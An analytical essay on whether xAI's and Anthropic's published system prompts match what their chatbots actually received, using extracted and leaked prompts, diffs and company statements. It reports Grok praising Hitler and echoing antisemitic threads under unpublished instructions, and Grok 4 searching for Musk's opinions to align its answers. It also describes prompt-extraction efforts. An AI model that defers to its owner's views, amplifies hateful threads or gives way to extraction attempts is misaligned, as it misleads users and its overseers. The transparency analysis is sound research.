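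None of the four files mentions South Africa, Musk or Trump, as one would expect if xAI had restored the prompt before publishing it. But the repository can't confirm either incident, because its history starts after both.

The steps missing from the four files matter more. Grok must have had other instructions for searching for the DeepSearch record and for producing the analysis that the reply bot works from. Walls found the February instruction in the part of the prompt that dealt with search results. If someone had added the same instruction to an earlier step in May, all four published files could have been accurate without showing it.

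The wording about scepticism also complicates xAI's account of another episode. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political narratives. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI attributed this reply to the unauthorised change. The Decoder also thought the reply might be a side effect of the change, which had reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. But the file that xAI published the next day, supposedly after repairing the prompt, contained much the same advice. The change may still have been the main cause, since Grok was giving mainstream answers about the Holocaust by 21 May, but nobody outside xAI could test this without the text of the change.

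### Text that the software fills in

The published files are templates, with variables and with switches that include or drop a passage depending on the user's settings. Both limit what a reader can learn from the files.

Switches do little to hinder checking, because the text they control is usually in the file. For example, the chat assistant's instructions about memory apply only if `enable_memory` is on, but anyone can read them. In Volcengine's copy, one switch, `is_vlm`, controls no text. The name probably refers to a vision-language model, which can read images. xAI may have deleted the text long ago and left the switch, or it may have removed the text from the file before publishing it.

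Variables are a bigger problem because the file shows where their text will go but not what it will be. This hardly matters for `time`, and `custom_instructions` and `custom_personality` appear to hold the user's own preferences. But a fourth variable, `dynamic_prompt`, has no explanation, and the software can put any text there.

Suppose xAI's software had placed the February sentence about Musk and Trump in `dynamic_prompt`. Grok would have received it with its other instructions, but the file on GitHub would still have contained the placeholder `dynamic_prompt` in its place. A diff of the repository would have shown no change, and xAI could have said truthfully that the published file was the one in use. Only extracting the prompt or noticing a change in Grok's answers would have revealed the sentence.

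There is no evidence that xAI used the variable in this way, but Grok's software had inserted unpublished text before. Willison recorded in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that in December 2024 Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. The chat assistant's published file has no variable for any of these, so xAI had either dropped this text by May or was inserting it somewhere else.

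xAI's one-line description of the repository doesn't cover run-time text, and Babuschkin's "Good point" was a reply about controls outside the prompt. The company could have dealt with most of the problem by publishing the possible contents of `dynamic_prompt`, or a filled-in example for each surface.

### Three extractions from before the release

Users extracted the chat assistant's prompt several times in the weeks before xAI published it. The leaked-system-prompts collection, which jujumilk3 started, has two copies titled *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), dated 23 April and 4 May. Both link to shared Grok conversations as their source. These links are good evidence that Grok, not the contributor, produced the text, though Grok could have invented or reworded it. A third copy, from 27 April, is by the GitHub user phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*.

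The copy from 23 April reads like an answer to a user. It first introduces the "system prompts and guidelines for Grok 3", then lists them under headings, mostly shortened to notes such as "Voice mode: iOS only". The copy from 4 May is a series of instructions to the model, such as "You can edit images if the user instructs you to do so." The table compares six passages in the three copies and the published file.

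| Passage | 23 April | 27 April | 4 May | Published, 16 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning not to make up information about prices | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Example of a salad recipe | Full recipe | Placeholders | Placeholders | No |
| Limit of one artifact per response | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for writing LaTeX | No | No | Yes | No |
| Instructions about memory | No | Yes | No | If switched on |
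| Voice mode | iOS only | iOS only | iOS only | iOS and Android |

An artifact here is a separate document or program that Grok creates for the user, and LaTeX is a typesetting language.

A diff of the collection's two copies would mark nearly every line, so someone who had only those copies could easily report that xAI had rewritten the prompt in eleven days. For instance, only the later copy includes the instruction not to make up information about subscription prices. But phrawzty's copy from 27 April already has this warning. xAI could have added it in the four days between the earlier copy and phrawzty's, but Grok more likely left it out when it condensed the passage on prices to two web addresses.

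The salad recipe is an error in the other direction. The copy from 23 April lists lettuce, tomato, cucumber, olive oil and salt, followed by four steps, while the example in the two later copies contains placeholders such as "Some ingredients descriptions here". Grok seems to have completed the example as if a user had asked for a recipe. It could fill a gap in a political instruction in the same way.

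The copy from 4 May lacks the limit of one artifact per response, but xAI had not necessarily removed the rule, because the copy is damaged. It breaks off in the middle of a sentence about artifacts and continues with notes on sound in games. In phrawzty's copy, the rule appears in the part that is missing here. The text may have been lost when the website displayed the special tags that surround artifacts.

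The LaTeX rules are the difference most likely to reflect a real change. The summary of 23 April could have left them out, but phrawzty's copy matches the other instructions almost line by line and doesn't have them either. xAI may have added them between 27 April and 4 May, or may have been using them for only some users.

The second person is therefore a useful sign that Grok is repeating its instructions rather than describing them, but it doesn't guarantee exact wording. phrawzty's copy is also in the second person, but it says that think mode is "Houdini activated" where the other texts say "only activated". It also has "content uploaded by users", where xAI's file and the copy from 4 May have the ungrammatical "content uploaded by user". This small correction shows that Grok, or the person copying, edited the text.

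### What the published file confirmed

The opening list of abilities in the 4 May copy matches xAI's file word for word, apart from passages that depend on settings. The copy is twelve days older than the repository, so it could not have been taken from there. That kind of copying is the main weakness of matches between public collections. The match is therefore good evidence that Grok could repeat its prompt accurately, and that xAI had published working text rather than a version polished for the public. The evidence covers only the chat assistant, because none of the three copies comes from the reply bot, where the May incident happened.

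The file also explains some of the differences between the copies. Its memory instructions depend on a switch, so phrawzty presumably had memory turned on and the other two users did not. The template uses "tapping" for phones and "clicking" for other devices, and phrawzty's copy has "clicking". The file also differs from all three copies in ways that look like edits. The copies say that voice mode works only on iOS, while the file adds Android and a warning that Grok 3.5 is not yet available.

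The instructions about artifacts are harder to explain. They take up more than half of phrawzty's copy, but the published file contains none of them. xAI may have removed them from the live prompt between 4 and 16 May, or left them out of the publication. Alternatively, the software may well have been inserting them where the template has `dynamic_prompt`. In both later copies they come directly after the sentence about the canvas panel and before the section on xAI's products, which is where `dynamic_prompt` sits in the template. An extraction made after 16 May, with the same features switched on, would help to decide between these explanations. If it still had the artifact instructions, the published file was accurate but left out more than half of what Grok received.

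## Grok from July 2025: live instructions missing from the repository

The prompt files that xAI put on GitHub in May 2025 had places where its software could insert more text, so readers could not be sure they had seen everything Grok received. Two months later, the reply bot on X began praising Hitler, and xAI traced this to instructions its software had added by mistake. At least one of those instructions had never been in the repository.

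### The repository and the bot, day by day

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to PolitiFact, xAI edited the published instructions over the holiday weekend. It added one instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and another not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

The day of the edit is uncertain. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the second line was in place by Sunday 6 July. In *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) cites Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, who dated the change to Monday. Both could be right, because late Sunday in California is already Monday further east.

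The table sets the public record beside the bot's behaviour, in Pacific time.

| July 2025 | What the repository showed | What the live bot did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 July | xAI adds the lines on biased media and politically incorrect claims | In a weekend thread, Grok links "subversive" themes in films to Jewish executives |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | No sign of a change | xAI's software starts adding eleven old instructions |
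| 8 July, daytime | No sign of the eleven instructions | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler"; xAI disables it at about 3:13 pm |
| 8 July, late | xAI deletes the line on politically incorrect claims and keeps the one on biased media | Offline |
| 9 to 11 July | Grok 4's official prompt permits politically incorrect claims | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 and sometimes searches for Musk's opinions |
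| 12 July | A sentence that xAI blames is nowhere in the history | xAI explains the incident, and the bot resumes its replies |
| 13 to 15 July | xAI adds instructions about opinions and identity | xAI says it has mitigated the problems with Grok 4 |

The evidence for the late edit on 8 July comes from a reposted news article, *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*, and from a diff that an anonymous newsletter, AI Central's *How Grok was Freed*, copied from GitHub. The newsletter's copy has lost the minus sign that marks a deleted line, but the diff's header shows that seven lines became six. GitHub diffs normally show three unchanged lines on each side of an edit, so the deleted line was the fourth, which is the one about politically incorrect claims.

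### xAI's account of 12 July

xAI posted its explanation on X overnight between 11 and 12 July. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, the company blamed an update to a "code path upstream" of the bot, meaning software that handles the material before the model receives it. The update had brought back "deprecated" instructions, a programmer's word for something retired but not yet deleted. xAI said this had nothing to do with the underlying language model.

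*groks instructies*, a Dutch page that reposts the statement, lists all eleven instructions. Some are harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and not promising users to take any action. Others told Grok to be "maximally based", to make jokes when appropriate, and to mention any news related to the post. Together, the eleven instructions are a little over 1,000 characters long.

xAI said it had identified three "operative lines" through ablations, experiments in which someone removes or changes one part at a time and watches the effect. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, the combined effect was that Grok went along with whatever hateful posts were already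 in a thread.

On the day this account came out, Willison compared it with the repository. The sentence beginning "You tell it like it is", which contains the words about offending people, was not in the published prompts or in any earlier version of them.

Two days before, Willison had looked for the cause in the repository and made what he called his best guess, the two lines from the holiday weekend. The guess was reasonable because the lines were new and concerned politics, and xAI had already deleted one of them. But xAI then blamed text that was not in the repository. An incomplete publication can therefore mislead even careful readers, because they can find a plausible cause in it and have no sign that other possible causes are missing.

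The published file was also misleading about how the bot would write. AI Central's copy includes an instruction to respond "in a clear, direct, and formal manner", but the added lines called for jokes and a human tone. Neither text alone gives the bot's full instructions on 8 July.

### Where the eleven instructions came from

Two of the eleven instructions match the files xAI published in May. "Avoid stating the obvious or simple reactions" is in the "Explain" button's prompt, according to Volcengine's copy, and the passage that describes Grok as "extremely skeptical" is in the reply bot's prompt. Several others use language similar to the May files but for a different purpose. For example, the "Explain" file calls for "based insights" and allows only directly relevant backstory, whereas the July text required Grok to mention any related backstory.

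This supports part of xAI's account, because it means that some of the text was written before July. The passage on scepticism was in use in mid-May, so if "deprecated" is accurate, xAI must have retired it within the next seven and a half weeks. The sentence about offending people can't be dated this way, so it could have been old or newly written.

xAI's statement isn't a perfect copy of the instructions either. In the Dutch repost, the full list has "You tell like it is", while the list of operative lines has "You tell it like it is". The statement later puts the words "follow the tone and context" in quotation marks, though none of the eleven lines has that wording. The first slip may belong to whoever reposted the text, but the second also appears in Engadget's quotation. A company that quotes its own prompt in a public apology may be paraphrasing, so the statement is better evidence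 that the instructions existed than of their exact wording.

### What the discrepancy proves

The discrepancy shows that the repository did not record everything that ran in production. The evidence is xAI's own statement that the sentence had been active for 16 hours, not an extracted prompt that the model might have invented or paraphrased. xAI had no reason to make up an admission that exposed a gap in its own transparency scheme.

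The sentence's absence from the repository doesn't prove that xAI had been hiding it for long. The repository's history starts in mid-May, so an instruction that xAI retired before then would not appear in it, even if every published file was accurate. The repository may have matched the live prompt until the update went live at 11 pm on 7 July.

The mismatch doesn't prove intent either, because the repository would look the same whether an engineer accidentally reactivated old code or someone deliberately changed the bot's instructions outside the published files. The detail of xAI's account counts in favour of an accident. xAI volunteered the text of the instructions, whereas in February users had already posted the instruction. But the account was also convenient for xAI, since it moved the blame from an edit the company had made openly that weekend to an unintended fault.

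xAI's account of the cause has a problem with dates. MS NOW describes a thread "over the weekend" in which a user asked whether a particular group was responsible for subversive themes in Hollywood, and Grok answered that Jewish executives dominate the major studios. The eleven instructions went live on Monday night, so they can't explain this reply. The question was a leading one, but NBC News found that before the update Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths" on the same subject. The published edits are a better candidate for the weekend's replies, and MS NOW also pointed out that xAI could have made other changes privately.

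There is separate evidence that the published edits influenced Grok. The Decoder reports that the New York Times repeatedly asked Grok political questions. After the early July edit, Grok said that data since 2016 associated the left with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, though it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. Part of this shift may come from Grok 4, which was released on 9 July, unless the Times used the same model throughout.

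The published file may also have contributed on 8 July itself. xAI said the line about tone made Grok go along with a thread instead of "refusing to respond to unsavory requests". But the published prompt, in AI Central's copy, told Grok to "never berate or refuse the user", a line xAI's statement doesn't mention. Most likely, the old and new instructions worked together, and xAI's experiments may have shown only which lines made the difference once the others were in place.

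Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt, because a small change of this kind could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the model's training matters more than the missing text, and even a complete repository would have explained little. The finding about transparency holds either way, because the repository omitted an instruction that was live in production.

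### Why automatic publishing would not be enough

In May 2025, a commenter under isaacfrond's link post *X Reveals Grok System Prompt* wrote that a public repository does not guarantee what its owner runs in production, and noted that xAI had not changed it in the five days since the first upload. After the July incident, users complained that the text xAI blamed for it had never appeared on GitHub, and that the company seemed to update the files by hand when someone remembered.

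Willison called the manual process inadequate and proposed that the repository update itself whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. That would keep the published files current, but it would have missed the eleven instructions because code added them to the prompt, possibly without any change to the prompt file. To include them, xAI would have had to publish the full prompt as the model received it, with users' personal details removed.

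Extraction might have revealed the missing instructions, but the reply bot is awkward to test. The published prompt limited its answers to 450 characters, so even a perfect copy of the eleven instructions would have taken three replies, all of them public. A tester would also have needed to try during the 16 hours the instructions were live, because by the next day the production prompt matched the repository.

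### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

When xAI launched Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes one of Willison's tests, in which he asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance as a source. Other users saw the same behavior with abortion and immigration, but a question about the best type of mango led to no such search.

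Grok 4's official prompt had no instruction to consult Musk, and for contentious topics it called for sources representing all parties. The reply bot had run on unpublished text a few days earlier, so it was natural to suspect a hidden instruction.

Willison thought it more likely that Grok inferred, from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, that Musk's views were relevant when someone asked for its own. The best evidence for this is that Grok gave a longer answer, with a range of sources and tables of arguments, when asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support. An instruction to check Musk's opinion on controversial subjects should apply to both questions, since the subject is the same. The test doesn't rule out hidden text, because an instruction that covered only Grok's personal opinions would also fit the results, but the simpler explanation accounts for everything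 users saw.

xAI's own explanation, posted on 15 July, was close to Willison's. The company said that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. It described a similar fault with the question "What is your surname?" Grok has no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself MechaHitler.

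This time the repository did record the response. On 13 July The Decoder found a comment in the updated prompt where a developer wrote that taking opinions from the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that xAI was working on a fix to the model. By 15 July xAI had added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. xAI also told Grok, in a separate change, not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. It later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction.

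A sentence missing from an extracted copy usually indicates an error in the copy, but the comment of 13 July may be an exception. Programmers often write comments in template files that the software removes before the model receives the text. If xAI did so here, Grok never received the published comment, and even a perfect extraction would not contain it.

If Grok 4 follows the instruction about identity, a copy of the system prompt extracted after 15 July is a little less likely to be an old leak that the chatbot found on the web.

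These edits show that xAI could update the repository quickly, but not that the live prompt changed at the same moment or that the new instructions worked. Evidence for that would have to come from repeating the original questions. The Decoder's headline attributes to xAI the claim that the searches stopped.

### The prompt of Grok 4 Heavy

On the same day as his finding about the missing sentence, Willison reported that Grok 4 Heavy would not show its prompt, though he later doubted that this was a deliberate block. His information came from an anonymous user through Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher. According to this account, Heavy sometimes began to output the prompt before something cut it off, which seemed to suggest a deliberate block.

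A filter that stops the answer once it detects the prompt could explain the cut-off, but so could the display fault. If the prompt begins with ordinary sentences and continues with tagged sections that the website can't show, the text would stop in the same way.

Another user's screenshot shows the start of Heavy's output. It calls Grok "a curious AI" and lists its abilities, including analysing "content uploaded by user", with no article before "user". Both phrases are in the files that xAI had published in May. They would appear whether Heavy had repeated a live prompt that xAI wrote in its usual style or had found an older prompt on the web. The output was not simply a copy of the May files, since it also lists things Grok cannot do, and the published prompt for the chat assistant has no such list.

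Anyone who wanted to compare Heavy's prompt with the repository therefore had neither a reliable extraction nor a file labelled as Heavy's. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed a prompt for Grok 4 on Grok's website and X, with no separate entry for Heavy. xAI may have used the same text for both, but the list doesn't show whether it did.

### The persona prompts of August 2025

Grok also has personas, characters with distinct voices and manners that users can talk to. In August 2025 the prompts of many of them became visible through Grok's website. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* lists Ani, an anime girl presented as a romantic partner, as well as a doctor and a therapist. Another persona's prompt describes "a crazy conspiracist" who has wild theories about everything and spends a lot of time on the forum 4chan.

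A prompt from a company's website is better evidence of exact wording than one extracted from a model, because no model generated the copy. But the prompt may not have been in use, because a website can contain prompts for features that the company has changed, withdrawn or not yet released.

The missing persona prompts are a clearer gap in the repository than the missing July instructions. The personas were products with their own prompts, not something xAI had added by accident for a few hours, and the institute's list from three months later includes none of them. The repository's one-line description mentions prompts for "our Grok chat assistant" and the reply bot, so xAI could argue that the personas fall outside it. But in May xAI had promised to publish Grok's system prompts without such a limit. Outsiders also have an obvious interest in reading the prompts for a chatbot that plays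 a doctor or a therapist, to judge whether its instructions are suitable.

### The repository in 2026

The company has since changed its name twice. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to Gizmodo (2026). On 4 October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence", according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). A week later the company's official X account had the new name, according to the Russian news report *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026). All three names refer to the same developer, whose GitHub account is still xai-org.

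The prompt repository last changed on 18 November 2025, according to a copy of xAI's GitHub page from 23 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute's later entry gives December, but GitHub's own date is the better evidence. The *grok-prompts* profile on SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, is consistent with GitHub's date. It puts the last change six months before the end of May 2026, although it also describes the repository as "actively updated".

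The November edition of the institute's indicator credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, but the updates stopped that month. The newest model on that edition's list of published prompts was Grok 4.

xAI has released a good deal since then. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* covers the first model under the SpaceXAI name, and the list of releases on xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page adds Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, new voice models, and Grok Bot, a set of agents that work around the clock and are separate from the reply bot on X. The repository can't contain instructions written for any of these products. If the reply bot now runs on one of the newer models, its published prompt may be out of date as well.

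xAI has not abandoned GitHub. It updated its repositories for X's recommendation algorithm and for Grok Build, its coding agent, on 10 September 2026. It had opened the code of Grok Build in July, hours after users objected that the tool could upload entire folders from their computers, as Willison (2026) describes in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. As with the prompts in May 2025, the publication followed a scandal.

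Outsiders still extract Grok's newer prompts. Researchers extracted one from Grok 4.1 Fast in 2026, and the guide to a community collection, *How to use*, lists entries for Grok 4.1 Beta, Grok 4.2 and the personas. But a difference between an extracted prompt and the repository can now be explained by the repository being out of date, since its newest official file dates from November 2025. No one seems to have reported a contradiction in 2026 as specific as the one Willison found. The lack of such reports is poor evidence that live and published prompts agree, because the July discrepancy came to light only when xAI quoted its own instructions, and xAI was still updating the files then.

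## Claude: a published core prompt and the blocks added to it

Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts in August 2024, nine months before xAI opened its repository. Alex Albert, who led Anthropic's work with outside developers, announced this on X. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reported that the release notes would include a separate prompt for each family of models and would cover the claude.ai website and the iOS and Android apps, but not the API.

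Anthropic also publishes no prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, which does office work for people who don't program. The published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 mentions other products, including a browsing agent for Chrome and assistants for Excel and PowerPoint, but Anthropic doesn't publish prompts for those either.

Anthropic dates every version. According to Willison (2026), *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the oldest entries are for Claude 3 and date from July 2024. When Anthropic edits a prompt without releasing a new model, it adds a second entry for the existing model. Haiku 4.5, for example, has its original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026.

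The published text covers Claude's conduct, including, in the Opus 4.7 version, what to refuse, how to format answers, how to treat people in distress, and how to discuss politics. It also lists six reminders that Anthropic may insert later in a chat, but doesn't include their wording. One of these is for long conversations, and Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message.

### Willison's repository

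Until 2026 Anthropic kept all the prompts on one page and put "updates between versions" in bold, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Bold type can't mark deletions, which can be just as revealing as additions. For example, the Opus 4.7 prompt dropped a sentence that told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

Willison's repository shows both. It uses Git, software that stores a project as a series of dated changes called commits. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that he gives each commit the date of Anthropic's original version, so GitHub displays the changes as if Anthropic had kept the files there.

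Each model family has a file that shows what changed from one model to the next, such as from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. (Fable is the family Anthropic recommends for the hardest tasks, above Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.) Each model also has its own file, which shows the edits Anthropic made without a new release. Opus 4 had two such edits. The Future of Life Institute counted three updates, probably because it included the original prompt.

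A program checks for new versions once a day and has GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, summarise each change. Willison chose another company's model mainly because instructions in Claude's prompt might influence how Claude summarises them.

These diffs don't rely on a chatbot to reproduce its prompt, so they avoid its copying errors. Willison also ran a script over every prompt in the archive and found that Fable 5.1's was the first with web addresses outside Anthropic's own sites. The addresses were for three organisations that give safety information about drugs. But the repository can only show changes to the text that Anthropic chooses to publish.

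### Johnson's copy of May 2025

In May 2025 Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who maintains the system_prompts_leaks collection, got Claude to reproduce its live prompt. Drew Breunig, who writes about AI software, counted 16,739 words in it, compared with 2,218 in the prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT.

Nearly 80 per cent of Johnson's text concerned tools, and roughly 3,400 words covered everything else. It defined 14 tools, and the description of the Google Drive search tool was more than 1,700 words long. Other passages covered when to search the web and how to cite sources. Five lines on Google services seemed to be quick fixes for particular mistakes. One was an instruction not to guess a person's email address from that of a colleague with the same first name.

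Breunig quotes two instructions from Johnson's copy, one on counting letters and one on classic puzzles. Both exactly match the prompt that Anthropic published for Claude 3.7 in February 2025, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. The match includes a grammatical error in the puzzle instruction, which tells Claude to quote the premises "word for word before inside quotation marks". A model that was paraphrasing would probably have corrected that phrase.

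Johnson's copy also includes a line about Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although it gives October 2024 as the end of Claude's reliable knowledge. Claude could not have learned this in training, so the line must have come from the prompt or from a web search.

The copy is imperfect. Johnson told Breunig that there were "various complications" in getting Claude to write the prompt out, and that he had posted it in several files, some tidied for human readers and one kept as close as he could to the original. A tester who compares Anthropic's page with a tidied file will find Johnson's edits among the differences.

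Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month and published its prompts. Willison compared them with a copy that Pliny had extracted. Pliny's copy began with the same material but also included text that Anthropic had not published, such as a rule about voice notes, settings for the model's reasoning, and 6,471 tokens (about 26,000 characters) of instructions on web search.

These instructions limited Claude to one quotation from its sources per answer, of fewer than 15 words, and barred it from ever reproducing song lyrics. They also barred it from admitting to copyright infringement "even if accused by the user", on the grounds that it is not a lawyer. Willison praised Anthropic for publishing its prompts but wrote that they were "not the full story".

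### The zep-us comparison

*Claude System Prompt Extraction*, a case study that the GitHub account zep-us published in early 2026, compares extracted prompts with Anthropic's text more systematically. The team extracted the prompts of three models on claude.ai, using several requests for each because the models at first abbreviated some passages. It then compared the section on Claude's behaviour with the official version.

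| Model | Anthropic's version | Extracted | Gap | Length of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 19 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 57 days | about 80,000 characters |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 52 days | about 170,000 characters |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6 February 2026 | 1 day | about 162,000 characters |

The team reports a high match rate, with identical core guidelines and differences mainly in the information about Anthropic's products and the knowledge cutoff. It shows the diffs but gives no overlap score.

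Harmless differences are most likely in these two places. In Anthropic's later published prompts, the passage on the knowledge cutoff contains a template variable for the current date, so even a perfect extraction will differ there. The product passage lists the newest models, and the official text for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 was more than seven weeks old when the team extracted their prompts. Anthropic revised the Haiku 4.5 prompt three days after the extraction, so it may have been editing the others around then too. The age of the text can't explain any difference in the product passage of the Opus 4.6 prompt, which the team extracted a day after its official date.

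The official text makes it possible to check one section of each copy. If Claude reproduced that section accurately, the tens of thousands of uncheckable characters about tools that it reproduced in the same way are more credible than they would be alone. But a model may copy ordinary prose accurately and still shorten long technical definitions. The team's copy of the Opus 4.6 prompt is longer than one of the two in the public collections and shorter than the other.

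The team's other checks are weaker. All three copies had the same overall structure, which the team took as evidence of a shared template. But the same people extracted all three, using the same method, from models that one company had trained. Copies of Claude's long prompts had also been public since May 2025, so newer models could have learned the general layout from them.

The team also had a group of AI agents consider four other explanations, including that the models were repeating training data. The agents rejected all four, but they had no access to the live prompt either. The best evidence against memorisation is that Anthropic's text for Opus 4.6 was only a day old at the time, although much of its wording had probably carried over from earlier models.

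### The missing rules for ending a conversation

Claude has a tool called `end_conversation`, which closes a chat permanently. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 allowed Claude to use the tool when a user mistreated it, after a single warning. The prompt for Fable 5.1 didn't mention the tool and instead advised Claude to stay helpful and keep its self-respect without becoming submissive.

Willison then asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, and it described the rules for using it. If a user asks Claude to end the chat, Claude first confirms that the user understands this is permanent. If a user is persistently abusive, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning, and ends the chat only if the abuse continues.

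When Willison asked where these rules came from, Fable 5.1 said they were in "a different layer". According to its explanation, the core prompt is followed by blocks that depend on the features enabled in the session. It listed blocks for ending conversations, memory, past chats, web search and citations, and creating files, and said the published prompt didn't include them. Willison concluded that Anthropic had again left out crucial portions.

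This explanation comes from Claude itself. Claude can read the text in its context, so it can reasonably report that a passage sits outside the core prompt. It can't see what Anthropic publishes unless someone shows it the page, but anyone can read the page and confirm that the rules are missing from it.

The rules themselves could have come from somewhere other than the live prompt. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so it may include news articles or older leaked prompts that describe the tool. The model wasn't repeating the published Fable 5 prompt, though, because that prompt had only one warning and no procedure for users who ask to end a chat.

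Other users can repeat the test without relying on what Claude tells them. They can ask Claude to end a chat, then see whether it asks for confirmation and whether the chat closes. The website closes the chat, so a model could not fake the closing. A positive result would show that the tool exists and that the procedure is roughly as described, but not the exact wording of the rules or where they sit in the prompt.

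A model's list of its own tools is less reliable for showing that a tool is absent than for showing that one is present. In April 2026 Willison asked Opus 4.7 for its tools, and it named 23, including web search and a weather service. `end_conversation` was not on the list. The tool may not have been available in that chat, or Claude may have left it out.

There is better evidence that the published text for Fable 5.1 was in use. It contains an example in which a user wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, a video game character protected by copyright, and offers a "comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead. Willison sent the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl, with "blazing" in place of "grinding". A model is very unlikely to choose that animal by chance. Anthropic could also have trained Fable 5.1 on the example, but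 the simplest explanation is that the passage was in the live prompt.

### What a diff of the core can miss

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, also made a diff, but from extracted copies of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts in Johnson's collection. His results agree with Willison's where the two overlap. Both found the same new sentence, word for word, telling Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Both also found that Anthropic had removed instructions telling Claude not to thank people merely for reaching out or encourage them to keep talking to it.

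This is good evidence that the extracted and published versions share a core. It would be weaker evidence if Johnson had copied the core from Anthropic's page, but he couldn't have got the rest of the text there.

Some changes were visible only in the extracted copies. Claude's memory feature stores facts about users between chats, and its instructions list sensitive details such as income and debts. Fable 5.1 made the list more precise, adding the amount someone had saved towards a goal but allowing Claude to store rent payments and the name of a user's bank. The search instructions had included a scale, from one tool call for a simple fact to between five and ten for deeper research. Anthropic replaced it with a sentence telling Claude to use as many as it needed. Breunig suspects that the newer model had been following the numbers too literally.

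Looking only at the published core can also make an old rule seem new. Anthropic had been using a version of its ban on reproducing song lyrics, at least in chats with web search, for more than a year before it added the ban to the core in September 2026. The search instructions in Pliny's copy of the Claude 4 prompt banned lyrics "in ANY form" in May 2025. The long section on lyrics in Fable 5.1's prompt appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over lyrics. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, and the lawsuit may well explain why Anthropic added the rule to the core when it did.

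If Fable 5.1's answer to Willison was accurate, the instruction telling Claude that it could end abusive conversations was still in another part of the prompt, even though the published diff showed it as removed.

Readers can correct some mistakes of this kind by checking older prompts in the archive. Breunig read the sentence about "honestly" as a quick fix for a habit of the new model, but Opus 4.6's prompt had a shorter version of the same instruction, which Anthropic removed for Opus 4.7. The passage on abusive users isn't new either. Opus 4.7's published prompt, preserved in a copy of Anthropic's *System Prompts* from May 2026, has nearly the same advice about self-respect, though that passage doesn't mention the tool. Both instructions look new if Fable 5.1 is compared only with Fable 5.

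### Mismatch or limit of scope

Whether Anthropic's omissions count as a mismatch depends on what it claims to publish. In May 2026, the introduction to its *System prompts* page promised updates to the "core system prompts" of claude.ai and the mobile apps, and said that these products "use a system prompt" to give Claude current information. Only the word "core" hinted that there was more, so a reader could easily have taken the published text for the whole prompt. A copy of the page from 27 October 2026 has much the same introduction.

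By 29 November Anthropic had rewritten the introduction. It now says that, for current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, "used in some chats with web search turned off". Other chats, including all those with web search on, use versions that it doesn't publish. The introduction gives no reason for withholding them. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied directly to Willison's criticism, so the rewritten introduction is the closest it has come to an answer.

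Between those two dates, on the day in November when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Pliny posted a text of 953,659 characters as the model's prompt. Anthropic's published version had 31,881 characters, about 3.3 per cent of that, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). This comparison has been much repeated. The leak may have prompted Anthropic to rewrite its introduction, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

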